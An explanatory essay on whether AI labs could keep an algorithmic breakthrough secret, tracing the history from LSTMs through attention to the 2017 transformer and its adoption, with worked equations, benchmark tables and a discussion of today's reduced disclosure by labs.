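# Could AI labs keep an algorithmic breakthrough secret? The move from LSTMs to transformers and the decline of open publication

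## What counts as a breakthrough, and what it means to keep one secret

In June 2017, eight researchers working at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which are computer programs that predict text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) gave the equations, the number and width of the layers, the training data, the hardware (one machine with eight graphics chips), the training settings and a link to the code. A competent outsider with a similar machine could repeat the smaller of the paper's experiments in twelve hours.

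OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and described it in a system card, the document that AI companies publish about a new model's abilities and risks. The data and training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions diverse, filtered datasets and reinforcement learning (training in which the model tries answers and a score rewards the good ones), but it gives no design, size or figure for computing power. On a form for the EU's AI Act, the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI ticked "More than 10 trillion tokens" for text, the highest of three ranges. Astra's design became known through the press, when Fortune (2026) and other outlets reported that OpenAI had built it as a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times. OpenAI's rival Anthropic is no more forthcoming. In *Behold Mythos!*, the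 education company DeepLearning.AI listed the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of two of Anthropic's 2026 models as undisclosed.

If a company today found something as useful as the transformer, it might use the discovery for months or years without describing it to anyone. Whether that could happen depends on how one measures usefulness and which part of the discovery the company hides.

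### Networks, training and architecture

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters or weights. Text enters as lists of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by its parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple rule to them and passes the output to the next layer. The last layer of a language model produces a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Before training, the parameters are random and the predictions are worthless. To train the network, researchers run it on a passage, compare its prediction with the token that actually came next, and shift each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more likely. They repeat this many times, over trillions of tokens for the largest models.

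Training lowers a score called the loss. For each token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. It is 0.69 if that probability was one half, 1.39 if it was one quarter, and zero if the model was certain. Researchers average the loss over text held out of training, so that memorising the training text doesn't improve the score.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the whole process takes. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, use the standard approximation C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. They also start from a formula for what the spending buys:

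L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, and E is a floor that no model of this kind can get below. The other two terms are the errors due to a finite model and finite data, and they shrink slowly as N and D grow. Each halving of the middle term requires multiplying the number of parameters by the same factor, so each further step costs companies that rely on size alone far more than the last.

An architecture is the arrangement of computations inside the network, meaning which numbers are combined and in what order. Before 2017, the leading language models were recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward. The best of these was the LSTM (long short-term memory). The transformer, introduced in 2017, changed the architecture by replacing stepwise reading with attention, an operation that lets each position in a sequence take a weighted mix of information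 from other positions. Architecture is separate from size, data and training procedure. Vaswani and colleagues built transformers of two sizes, with 65 million and 213 million parameters. Their data were 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences. Their training procedure included a rule that made the parameter adjustments larger over the first 4,000 steps and smaller afterwards. A researcher can change any one of these without changing the others. Looping, for example, sends the same numbers through the same layers again, which changes the architecture without necessarily changing the parameter count.

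An algorithmic advance is any change of method that gets better results from the same compute, or the same results from less. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, includes methods for training a model, improving it after its main training, running it efficiently, and getting better answers out of it. The next discovery on the scale of the transformer might be a way of choosing data, or of training on the model's own attempts, with no change to the architecture.

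### Measuring an advance in units of compute

Algorithmic advances are hard to compare directly because they are measured in different units. One method might lower the loss by a tenth, while another adds eight points on a mathematics test. Researchers therefore convert both improvements into compute. If an old method needs 10 units of compute to reach a certain score and a new method needs only 1, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is 10.

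*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how to measure the gain from a new method. Researchers train a model with the old method using compute C, then apply the new method with the same compute and record the better score. They then estimate C′, the compute the old method would have needed to reach that score. The gain is C′/C. Both models must be trained as well as their methods allow, because a poorly trained old model would need more compute to catch up, which would overstate the gain.

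The figure is easy to overinterpret because it applies to a particular task. Davidson and colleagues estimated gains for methods that developers apply after the main training, using other people's published results, and they had little confidence in any single estimate. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that learned from human demonstrations and preferences, they estimated a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions, more than 130 on some other language tests, and none on many more. The method was therefore not equivalent to multiplying OpenAI's computing power by 3,900 across all tasks.

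The gain from a breakthrough can also depend on scale. Ho and colleagues calculate that a 2022 revision of the rules for splitting compute between model size and data cut the compute needed for the largest models by a factor of two to four, depending on the model's size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers with LSTMs at several scales because the gain can vary in this way. A lab that tests a new idea on a small model may therefore see a much smaller or much larger gain than the idea would bring in a large one.

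No agreed threshold defines a breakthrough, but an advance can be compared with the field's usual pace. From more than 200 evaluations of language models between 2012 and 2023, Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. A single discovery that cut the compute needed tenfold would be large enough to count as a breakthrough, because it would put one lab ahead by about 27 months of the whole field's progress in methods, or by between 17 months and nearly four years across the range.

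### Four things a lab can withhold

A lab that wants to keep a breakthrough secret has four separate things to guard.

- **The idea** is the principle of the advance, often short enough to say aloud. Participants in the RAND workshop thought that the attention mechanism in the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.
- **The working recipe** is everything that makes the idea pay at full size: settings, data, code and a good deal of engineering. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code.
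- **The trained model** is a file of parameters. A company can lock the file up and still sell its use over the internet.
- **The capability** is the fact that a machine can now do a certain thing, whoever built it and however it works.

An invented company shows how freely these come apart. Tarn discovers that presenting training texts in an unusual order gives a gain of 10, and uses the method to train a large model that can lay out a computer chip in an hour. Tarn then has choices, among them these:

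| What Tarn does | Idea | Recipe | Trained model | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the model only inside the company | secret | secret | secret | secret |
| Sells access to it over the internet | secret | secret | secret | public |
| Offers the parameters for download and is silent about the training | secret | secret | public | public |
| Publishes the principle, with results from a toy model | public | secret | secret | secret |
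| Publishes the principle and its full code and data, but never mentions the large model | public | public | secret | secret |
| Offers the parameters for download but keeps back the prompts that bring out the chip design | secret | secret | public | secret |

Something close to the case in the last row has happened by accident. Asking a model to reason step by step requires no retraining, and Davidson and colleagues estimate its gain at more than 9 on many tests. Before researchers discovered this technique, people were already using models that could perform better than anyone had seen.

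Tarn's advance is a training method, so the company can release a model for download without revealing it. The rows with a download would change if Tarn had instead discovered a new architecture, because nobody can run a file of parameters without knowing the arrangement of computations that it fits. A company can keep an architecture hidden behind an internet service for as long as its staff keep quiet, but it can't hide the architecture of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

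Real companies mix the categories too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) names the general family of the design, a transformer that activates only some of its parameters for each token. It credits part of the model's improvement to "developments to the model architecture" without saying what they were. The public knows that there was an advance and roughly where it lies, but doesn't know the idea or the recipe. In April 2026 Anthropic publicly reported a large increase in capabilities in Claude Mythos Preview and, because of that increase, released the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

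The four also differ in their value to a rival. Anyone with the hardware to run a stolen model can use it immediately. An idea or a recipe is useless without compute, data and engineers, but, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, its owner can apply it to successive generations of models. Even the news that a capability exists is useful, because rivals then know there is something to find.

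### Three questions that need different evidence

"Could a lab keep a breakthrough secret?" runs together three questions, and a yes to one settles little about the others.

We can judge whether labs withhold their advances by comparing what they publish with what later emerges from papers, leaks and former staff. Silence alone is weak evidence, because a company that doesn't describe its architecture may be hiding a discovery or hiding that it has none. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI's approach in Astra resembles one that Geiping and colleagues had published the year before. If so, the idea was already public, and OpenAI kept secret its decision to use it and whatever it took to make it work in a very large model.

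A method's exclusivity period runs from a lab's first use of it to the first working public equivalent. If a lab adopts a method one March and a university group posts a working version the following January, the period is ten months. The start date, if it becomes known at all, usually comes from the lab itself long afterwards. The end date is easier to find but can mislead, since a competitor may have had the method privately for half a year before anyone published it. Secrets that are still being kept have no end date, so any list of measured periods is biased towards secrets that didn't last. Exclusivity can also lose its value before it ends. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish the time until another party finds the same method from the time until something better makes it irrelevant.

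A decisive lead is an advantage so large and lasting that rivals cannot catch up before its owner uses it to lock in dominance. Whether a secret breakthrough provides one depends as much on the size of the gain and on rivals' compute as on how long the secret lasts. A rival with ten times the compute can cancel a tenfold gain without learning how it works. Rivals' normal progress also erodes the advantage over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate recent growth at about threefold a year from better methods and fivefold from more compute, or fifteenfold combined. At that pace, a lab that stood still on a secret tenfold gain would lose its advantage in about ten months.

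Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that some developers get more out of their compute than others, but that at the frontier, training compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance. This is good evidence that no secret method determined which developers led in those years. It is weaker evidence about whether a secret method could do so in future, because a single large advance might not resemble the average of several hundred small ones, and because a model that a lab kept for its own use would not appear in a study of released models.

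## From recurrent networks to transformers, 1997 to 2017

The transformer came twenty years after the LSTM. Researchers at several universities and companies worked out the steps in between and published them in enough detail for others to copy. How long Google could have kept the transformer secret depends partly on how much of it was already public by June 2017.

### How a recurrent network reads, and why its training signal fades

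A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates the list once for every word. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, write the standard version as

hₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + W₂hₜ₋₁)

yₜ = W₃hₜ

Here xₜ is the list of numbers that represents word t, hₜ is the hidden state after that word, and yₜ is the output. The three Ws are tables of parameters, the same at every step, and σ (the sigmoid) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. In the sentence "The keys that the man left on the table are missing", the network combines an empty state with "The", combines the result with "keys", and continues this way to the end. By the time it predicts "are", whatever it retained of "keys" has gone through seven more updates.

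If the network wrongly predicts "is", part of the error comes from how it stored "keys" seven words earlier. To find the right adjustment, the training procedure passes an error signal back along the same chain, one word at a time. Each step multiplies the signal by a parameter and by the slope of σ. If that product is 0.9, about half the signal is left after seven steps but only about 0.00003 of it after 100, so the network learns practically nothing from a word that far back. If the product is 1.1, the signal grows about 14,000-fold over 100 steps and the adjustments become unstable.

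Sepp Hochreiter analysed the problem in his 1991 diploma thesis in Munich. The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 0.25, so the signal shrinks along any connection whose parameter is smaller than 4. Larger starting parameters don't help much, because they push the sigmoid into its flat regions, where the slope falls faster than the parameter grows.

### The gated memory of the LSTM

The error signal keeps its strength only if the factor at each step is exactly 1. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced a memory cell that meets this requirement. The cell feeds its value back to itself with a fixed weight of 1.0 and no squeezing function, so the value persists and the error signal travels back through the cell unchanged.

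On its own, such a cell is hard to train. The same incoming parameter has to let "keys" in and keep "table" out, and training pulls it both ways. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore added gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every step. In simplified notation, with φ and ψ as squeezing functions:

input gate: iₜ = σ(Wᵢxₜ + Uᵢhₜ₋₁)

output gate: oₜ = σ(Wₒxₜ + Uₒhₜ₋₁)

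memory: sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + iₜ · φ(Wₛxₜ + Uₛhₜ₋₁)

output: hₜ = oₜ · ψ(sₜ)

One cell might record whether the subject of a sentence is plural. At "keys", the input gate is near 1 and the memory rises from 0 to 1. The input gate then stays near 0 through "that the man left on the table", so the memory remains at 1. The output gate opens when the verb is due. During training, the error at the verb passes back through the memory to "keys" and is multiplied by 1 at every step, so it would not shrink even over 100 words.

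Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested the design on artificial problems, some of which required the network to carry information across more than 1,000 steps. One standard problem was the embedded Reber grammar, a set of rules for strings of letters in which an early letter determines a late one. According to *Long Short-Term Memory*, a page from an online course at Willamette University, an older training method sometimes learned the grammar after about 100,000 strings, while the LSTM always learned it, usually after about 10,000.

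The 1997 cell could only add to its memory. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, found that it failed on continuous streams of input that nobody had cut into separate sequences. Without a reset, as the abstract of *Learning to forget* explains, the state can grow until the network breaks down. Their remedy was a third gate, the forget gate fₜ, which scales the old memory before anything new goes in:

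sₜ = fₜ · sₜ₋₁ + iₜ · φ(Wₛxₜ + Uₛhₜ₋₁)

The forget gate brings back a factor below 1, but the network learns when to apply it. A gate value of 0.9 leaves 0.00003 of the signal after 100 steps, as before. A value of 0.999 leaves 90 per cent, and a value of 0 clears the cell for the next sentence.

### Translation and the fixed-length bottleneck

The LSTM became a serious tool for translation in 2014, when Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, all at Google, used two of them to translate English into French. The first, the encoder, read the English sentence. The second, the decoder, started from the encoder's final state and wrote the French one word at a time. Each LSTM had four layers of 1,000 cells, and the final state consisted of 8,000 numbers. The decoder received only these numbers from the encoder, however long the English sentence was.

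Translation researchers score systems with BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human one. On a public English–French test, five of these LSTMs working together scored 34.81. A conventional system that translated phrase by phrase scored 33.30, and the best result of any kind was 37.0. Training took about ten days on a machine with eight graphics chips (GPUs).

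When Sutskever and colleagues reversed the word order of the English input sentences, a single model's score rose from 25.9 to 30.6. Reversal leaves the average distance between a word and its translation unchanged, but it puts the first few English words close to the first few French ones. They suspected that these short distances helped training get started. That explanation fits the problem of the fading signal, which the LSTM had only partly solved.

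In the same month, September 2014, a group in Montreal removed the restriction to a fixed-length summary. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one encoder state hⱼ for every source word j, and let the decoder draw on all of them. Before writing word i, a small network a compares the decoder's previous state sᵢ₋₁ with each hⱼ and produces a score. The scores become weights that add up to 1, and the decoder receives the weighted sum:

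eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ)

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ

With attention, the decoder gets a new summary c for each word it produces, weighted towards the source words relevant to that word.

Bahdanau and colleagues trained models with and without attention on the same data for about the same number of hours. With training sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the BLEU score from 17.82 to 26.75. A model with attention scored 21.50 after training only on sentences of up to 30 words, which was still higher than the 50-word model without attention. The models without attention tended to mistranslate the later part of a sentence. Given a passage about a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker", one ended its translation with words meaning "based on his state of health".

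Some evidence counted against a bottleneck. Sutskever and colleagues reported that their LSTMs, trained on reversed source sentences, had no trouble with long sentences. A single one of those models scored 30.59, above the 28.45 of the best Montreal model. But the Google model was far larger and had a larger vocabulary. Montreal's comparison of models with and without attention is better evidence about attention, because little else differed between them.

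Other groups soon adopted the method. In November 2015, *Multi-task Sequence to Sequence Learning* cited four papers that had found attention crucial to this kind of model. Łukasz Kaiser, one of its authors, later co-authored the transformer paper.

### What recurrence cost Google in 2016

Google then built attention into its translation product and published the design. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster et al., 2016) describes an LSTM translator with eight encoder layers, eight decoder layers and an attention network between them. On simple isolated sentences, human raters found 60 per cent fewer errors on average in its translations than in those of Google's phrase-based system. A basic English–French model took about six days to train on 96 GPUs.

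Much of the engineering went into keeping those GPUs busy. A GPU contains thousands of small arithmetic units and is fast only when most of them have work at once. A recurrent layer can't start on word 2 before it has finished word 1. Wu and colleagues therefore put each layer on its own GPU, so that the second layer could work on word 1 while the first moved on to word 2.

Google had more hardware than almost anyone, but it still had to choose an architecture that limited how long layers on different GPUs waited for one another. A layer that also reads the sentence from right to left finishes its output for word 1 only at the very end, so the layer above has to wait. Google therefore used only one such layer, at the bottom. It also computed attention from the lowest decoder layer, because using the top one would have left the decoder unable to use more than one GPU.

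### Ways of reading without the queue

In *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*, Gehring, Auli and colleagues (2017) at Facebook replaced recurrence with convolution, computing each position from a fixed window of neighbours in the layer below. With a five-word window, a stack of six layers covers 25 words. Positions in the same layer don't depend on each other, so a GPU can process a whole sentence at once during training.

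Their design had several other features that soon appeared in the transformer. It added a list of numbers representing each word's position to the list representing the word itself. It had a separate attention step in each decoder layer, whereas the 2014 design had only one attention step. Raising the number of attention steps from one to five slowed training by only 4 per cent. It also computed the attention scores as dot products, multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

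The Facebook system scored 25.16 on English–German and 40.51 on English–French, compared with 24.61 and 39.92 for Google's LSTM. Training the English–French model still took about 37 days on eight GPUs. Gehring and colleagues released their code and trained models in May 2017, a month before the transformer paper.

Convolution still left distant words several layers apart, whereas attention can connect them directly. A group at Google had already tried using attention without recurrence or convolution. In *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) classified pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Their model compares every word of one sentence with every word of the other, pairs each word with a weighted mix of its likely counterparts, processes each pair separately and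 adds up the results.

The model built by Parikh and colleagues classified 86.3 per cent of the test pairs correctly with 382,000 parameters. An LSTM-based model by Cheng, Dong and Lapata had reached the same accuracy with 3.4 million. Parikh and colleagues then added attention between the words within each sentence, an idea they took from the LSTM-based model, and reached 86.8 per cent. They calculated that for short sentences their model needed about as much arithmetic as an LSTM, but could do it for all the words in parallel.

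The model used almost no information about word order. Given a sentence in which horses pull a carriage with a dog in it, both versions accepted the statement that the horses were riding in a carriage pulled by a dog. Choosing among three labels is also much easier than writing a translation, so the result did not show whether attention alone could generate text. Jakob Uszkoreit was one of the four authors. A year later, the transformer paper's contribution note credited him with proposing to replace recurrence with self-attention, meaning attention within a single sequence.

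### The transformer's central calculation

For every word, a transformer layer multiplies the word's list of numbers by three tables of parameters to make three new lists: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one word's query with another word's key sets how much the first word takes from the second. The value is what it takes. With all the queries stacked into a table Q, the keys into K and the values into V, the formula that Vaswani and colleagues gave is

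Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the number of entries in a query or key. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

To work out the result for "eat" in the sentence "Birds eat worms" with d = 4, suppose its query is (2, 0, 1, 1). A real network would learn these numbers, but here they are made up.

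| Word | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| eat | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 1) |
| worms | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The output for "eat" is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 1) + 0.24 × (1, 1), or about (0.91, 0.33). It consists mostly of "Birds", with some "worms" and a little of "eat" itself. The other two words get their outputs in the same way from their own queries. None of the three calculations depends on another's result, so a GPU can do them together as a few multiplications of whole tables.

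Training can depend on the division by √d. Without it, the weight on "Birds" would be 0.87, and longer lists would concentrate the weight even more. If the entries are random with variance 1, a dot product of 64-entry lists typically has a size of about 8, and softmax then puts nearly all the weight on one word. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that softmax's slopes then become too small for training to make progress. This problem is related to the fading signal that Hochreiter had found in 1991.

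Some further parts turn this calculation into a translator:

- Each layer runs eight attention calculations side by side, with 64 entries each, because a single one averages everything into one mix. In a test with the total computation held constant, a single calculation cost 0.9 BLEU.
- Attention ignores order. If "Birds" and "worms" swapped places in the example, the output for "eat" would be the same. The transformer therefore adds a pattern of sine and cosine values to each word to mark its position. Learned position numbers like those in the Facebook system worked equally well.
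- In the decoder, a mask sets the scores for later words to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. During training the correct translation is already available, so the network can practise predicting every word of it simultaneously without seeing the answers.

The decoder processes words in parallel only during training. A trained transformer still writes a translation one word at a time, because each word depends on the ones before it.

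### Counting operations and steps

Vaswani and colleagues compared the cost of a layer for a sequence of n words, each with d numbers. Self-attention compares every pair of words, which takes on the order of n²d operations. A recurrent layer multiplies each word's numbers by a d × d table, which takes on the order of nd². For a sentence of 50 words and d = 512:

| | Self-attention | Recurrent layer |
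|---|---|---|
| Operations | 50² × 512 = 1.28 million | 50 × 512² = 13.1 million |
| Steps that must happen in order | a fixed number | 50 |
| Longest path between two words | 1 step | about 50 steps |

The tenfold saving in operations overstates the transformer's advantage because it counts only attention. A complete layer also passes each word through a small feed-forward network, which requires a number of operations that grows as nd², as in a recurrent layer. The saving also reverses for long texts. At 5,000 words, attention needs about ten times as many operations as recurrence. Vaswani and colleagues anticipated this and suggested limiting each word's attention to nearby words.

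The other two rows matter more. When 50 steps must run in order, most of a GPU's arithmetic units sit idle unless the GPU processes many sentences at once, and its memory limits how many fit. With a fixed number of steps, the units can process every word of every sentence together. The short path also helps keep the error signal from fading. If the signal keeps 0.9 of its strength at each step, about 0.6 per cent remains after 49 recurrent steps, while attention connects the same two words directly.

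### The 2017 scores

The paper listed its results beside those of the leading systems. An ensemble combines the predictions of separately trained models. The mixture-of-experts LSTM was another Google design from 2017. Its first author, Noam Shazeer, later co-authored the transformer paper.

| System | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Training operations, German | Training operations, French |
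|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, LSTM | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Gehring and colleagues, convolution | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Mixture-of-experts LSTM | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Gehring and colleagues, ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

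The German result is the strongest. The base model trained for 12 hours on eight GPUs and beat every earlier system, including ensembles. It used about a third as many operations as the rival single model that needed the fewest. The big model trained for three and a half days and scored another point higher, but it used about as many operations as Google's LSTM.

The French result is more mixed. The base model did worse than the single LSTM and convolutional models. The paper gives two scores for the big model, 41.8 in the abstract and the table of results but 41.0 in the text. Either score beats every other single model in the comparison. The higher one also beats all three ensembles listed for French, but the lower one loses to two of them. The big model needed less than a fifth of the operations of the best other single model.

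Comparing GPU time exaggerates the saving because the transformer ran on newer and faster chips. The Facebook model for French took 296 GPU-days and the big transformer took 28, a ratio of more than ten, but the ratio in estimated operations is about 6.5. Even this ratio doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture, because it compares two complete systems, each with its own tuning. Researchers measured that effect separately in later experiments.

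Vaswani and colleagues tried one task outside translation, marking the grammatical structure of English sentences. With little tuning and only 40,000 training sentences, the transformer scored 91.3, just under the 91.7 of the best comparable system. This was early evidence that the design worked beyond translation, though there is no hint in the paper of a general-purpose chatbot.

### Who had the idea first

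Jürgen Schmidhuber, co-author of the LSTM paper, dates the first transformer to 1991, 26 years before Google's. In his June 2026 essay *Munich 1991*, he describes a technical report of 26 March 1991 as "the first kind of Transformer". The report introduced fast weight programmers, in which one network continually rewrites the parameters of another.

The claim has real mathematics behind it. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, set out the formal link. For each word, the slow network produces a key k and a value v, and adds their product to the fast network's parameter table W:

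Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

Applying the table to a query q gives the sum of all the stored values, each weighted by the dot product of its key with q. In "Birds eat worms" the dot products were 4, 0 and 2, so the output for "eat" would be 4 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (6, 2). This operation is attention without the softmax, and researchers now call it unnormalised linear attention. The table stays the same size however long the text is, so the computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than to its square, an advantage that Schmidhuber still stresses.

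Some of the dispute is about the word "attention." Turing Post's *Who came up with the term "attention"?* reports Schmidhuber's claim that he coined the term in a 1992 paper on fast weights, but objects that the term never appears there. The newsletter writer akmaier points out in *Five Months in Munich* that a 1993 follow-up did refer to learned internal spotlights of attention. The term matters less than the 1991 computation, which is the same as one form of attention.

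The 1991 work on fast weights is not the same as the 2017 transformer, which combined softmax attention with parallel heads, position signals, normalisation and a training recipe in a form that suited GPUs. akmaier concludes that the transformer was not simply invented in 1991, but that the early work was more than a vague precursor. That seems right, and the early work also seems to have deserved a citation. Vaswani and colleagues cited the LSTM paper but none of the reports on fast weights.

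The work that Google did draw on also had a forerunner. Both translation papers of September 2014 credit Alex Graves, who used a kind of attention to generate handwriting in 2013. In Graves's version, the focus could only move forwards along the text. Bahdanau and colleagues let it jump anywhere, which translation requires because languages order words differently.

The 1991 report on fast weights was public, so secrecy does not explain why nobody used the idea to build a competitive translation system for more than two decades. Computing was then vastly more expensive, and many of the other parts such a system needed did not exist.

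### How short the last step was

By 2017 the other parts existed, and most came from outside the team that assembled them. The transformer paper cites 40 works. Attention came from Montreal, layer normalisation from Toronto, and both a method for splitting rare words into pieces and an early form of attention within a sentence from Edinburgh. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make deep networks trainable, came from Microsoft. Facebook had shown that a translation model without recurrence could beat an LSTM.

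Google's team added the scaling factor, the parallel heads and the decision to drop both recurrence and convolution. According to the paper's note on contributions, Niki Parmar tested "countless model variants", and the team spent long days rebuilding the software. The new idea can be stated in one sentence, but most of the labour went into working out the details of the design and training.

If Google had not published the transformer in June 2017, Facebook's researchers would have been the obvious candidates to discover it. Their model already had parallel training, dot-product attention in every decoder layer and position embeddings, and the work of Parikh and colleagues was public. They would still have needed to replace the convolutions with self-attention. A reasonable guess is that someone would have tried this within a year or two.

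It is still a guess, and the same history gives some reasons to doubt it. Any invention looks inevitable once its ingredients are listed afterwards. Self-attention was public for at least a year before the transformer paper, yet Vaswani and colleagues knew of no earlier translation model that relied on it entirely. The team that built one included a co-author of the 2016 attention model, who may have understood better than outsiders what it could do.

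The last step was also short because the earlier ones had been published. If the Montreal group had kept attention secret in 2014, Google's 2016 translator and Facebook's 2017 one would have lacked a central part until someone rediscovered it. When a single lab withholds a discovery and the others keep publishing, its rivals already know nearly everything else they need. Each lab may have to make several discoveries alone if all of them withhold their work, and we can't use a single history from an open period to estimate how long that would take.

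## How the transformer spread, and which later designs were published

Google released the transformer in two stages. The preprint went online on 12 June 2017. A week later Kaiser (2017), in *Accelerating Deep Learning Research with the Tensor2Tensor Library*, released the software that the transformer team had helped build and had used for its experiments, which gave outsiders a working implementation as well as the idea. Kaiser wrote that most published deep-learning systems took a lot of engineering to reproduce and often worked for only one problem or architecture.

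### Adoption, month by month

Other developers took between five months and more than three years to adopt the transformer, depending on the field. Several of the most admired systems of 2018 still used LSTMs.

| Date | Months after the preprint | System | Core design |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 5 | Salesforce and University of Hong Kong translator that writes all the words of a sentence at once | transformer |
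| December 2017 | 6 | Sockeye, Amazon's translation toolkit | LSTM, convolution or transformer, as the user prefers |
| January 2018 | 7 | Google model that writes Wikipedia-style articles | transformer (decoder only) |
| January 2018 | 7 | ULMFiT, a method for classifying texts | LSTM |
| February 2018 | 8 | ELMo, which gives each word a representation that depends on its sentence | LSTM |
| June 2018 | 12 | OpenAI's GPT | transformer (decoder only) |
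| June 2018 | 12 | OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2 | LSTM |
| October 2018 | 16 | Google's BERT | transformer (encoder only) |
| October 2019 | 28 | BERT in Google Search | transformer |
| October 2020 | 40 | Google's Vision Transformer, for recognising images | transformer |
| November 2020 | 41 | DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 wins a contest in predicting protein shapes | modified transformer |

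GPT and BERT relied on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict words in general text before being trained for a particular task. GPT learned from more than 7,000 unpublished books and, after a little further training, beat the previous best result on 9 of 12 language tests. Four months later BERT, which could use the words on both sides of a missing word, set records on 11 tests. Google released BERT's parameters within weeks but took another year to add the model to its search engine, where it initially affected about one in ten English queries in the United States.

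Vaswani and colleagues named images, audio and video as their next targets in 2017, but the Vision Transformer, which applied the design to image recognition, came 40 months later. Its team, which included Uszkoreit, cut each picture into small squares and fed them to the network as if they were words. Trained on the field's standard set of 1.3 million pictures, the model did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size. It pulled ahead only after training on far larger collections, so anyone who had tried the idea on an ordinary dataset would have had good reason to drop it.

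### Why good researchers kept their LSTMs

ULMFiT and ELMo got their gains from pretraining, which works with both LSTMs and transformers. ULMFiT used three LSTM layers and cut errors by 18 to 24 per cent on most of the six datasets it was tested on. ELMo used two LSTM layers in each direction and improved on the best previous results for six tasks. Both teams already had well-tuned LSTM recipes, and changing the architecture at the same time would have added a second risk.

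OpenAI announced OpenAI Five two weeks after GPT, so ignorance of the transformer can't explain why it used an LSTM. A Dota 2 match lasts about 45 minutes, during which the program makes some 20,000 decisions. An LSTM carries a memory of fixed size from one decision to the next, whereas attention would have to process a record that keeps growing. Transformers were also hard to train by reinforcement learning. In October 2019, six months after OpenAI Five had beaten the world champions, DeepMind researchers published a modified version that trained reliably.

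Even in translation, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM wasn't settled. In April 2018 a Google team that included several of the transformer's inventors applied training techniques developed for newer designs to an LSTM translator, which then beat the transformer on both 2017 benchmarks. Google began using transformers in its translation product that year. In June 2020 the company described a system with a transformer encoder and a recurrent decoder. Most of the gain in quality had come from the encoder, and the recurrent decoder was faster than a transformer decoder.

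An informed researcher in 2018 could therefore see that the transformer trained quickly and translated slightly better than rival designs, at least before its techniques were added to them. They could only guess that it would have an advantage at much larger scale.

### What travelled by paper, by code and by people

OpenAI needed only the published paper to start working on transformers. Soon after it appeared, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief researcher, suggested that his colleague Alec Radford work on the idea, and this led to GPT. Sutskever had known the transformer team when he worked at Google, which may have made him quicker to take the paper seriously.

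Published code made the transformer available to people who could not have rebuilt it from equations. In April 2018 Alexander Rush at Harvard published a line-by-line implementation with commentary, which many students used to learn the design. Google also released BERT's trained parameters, so a university group could adapt the model to a new task in hours on one machine, without paying for the pretraining.

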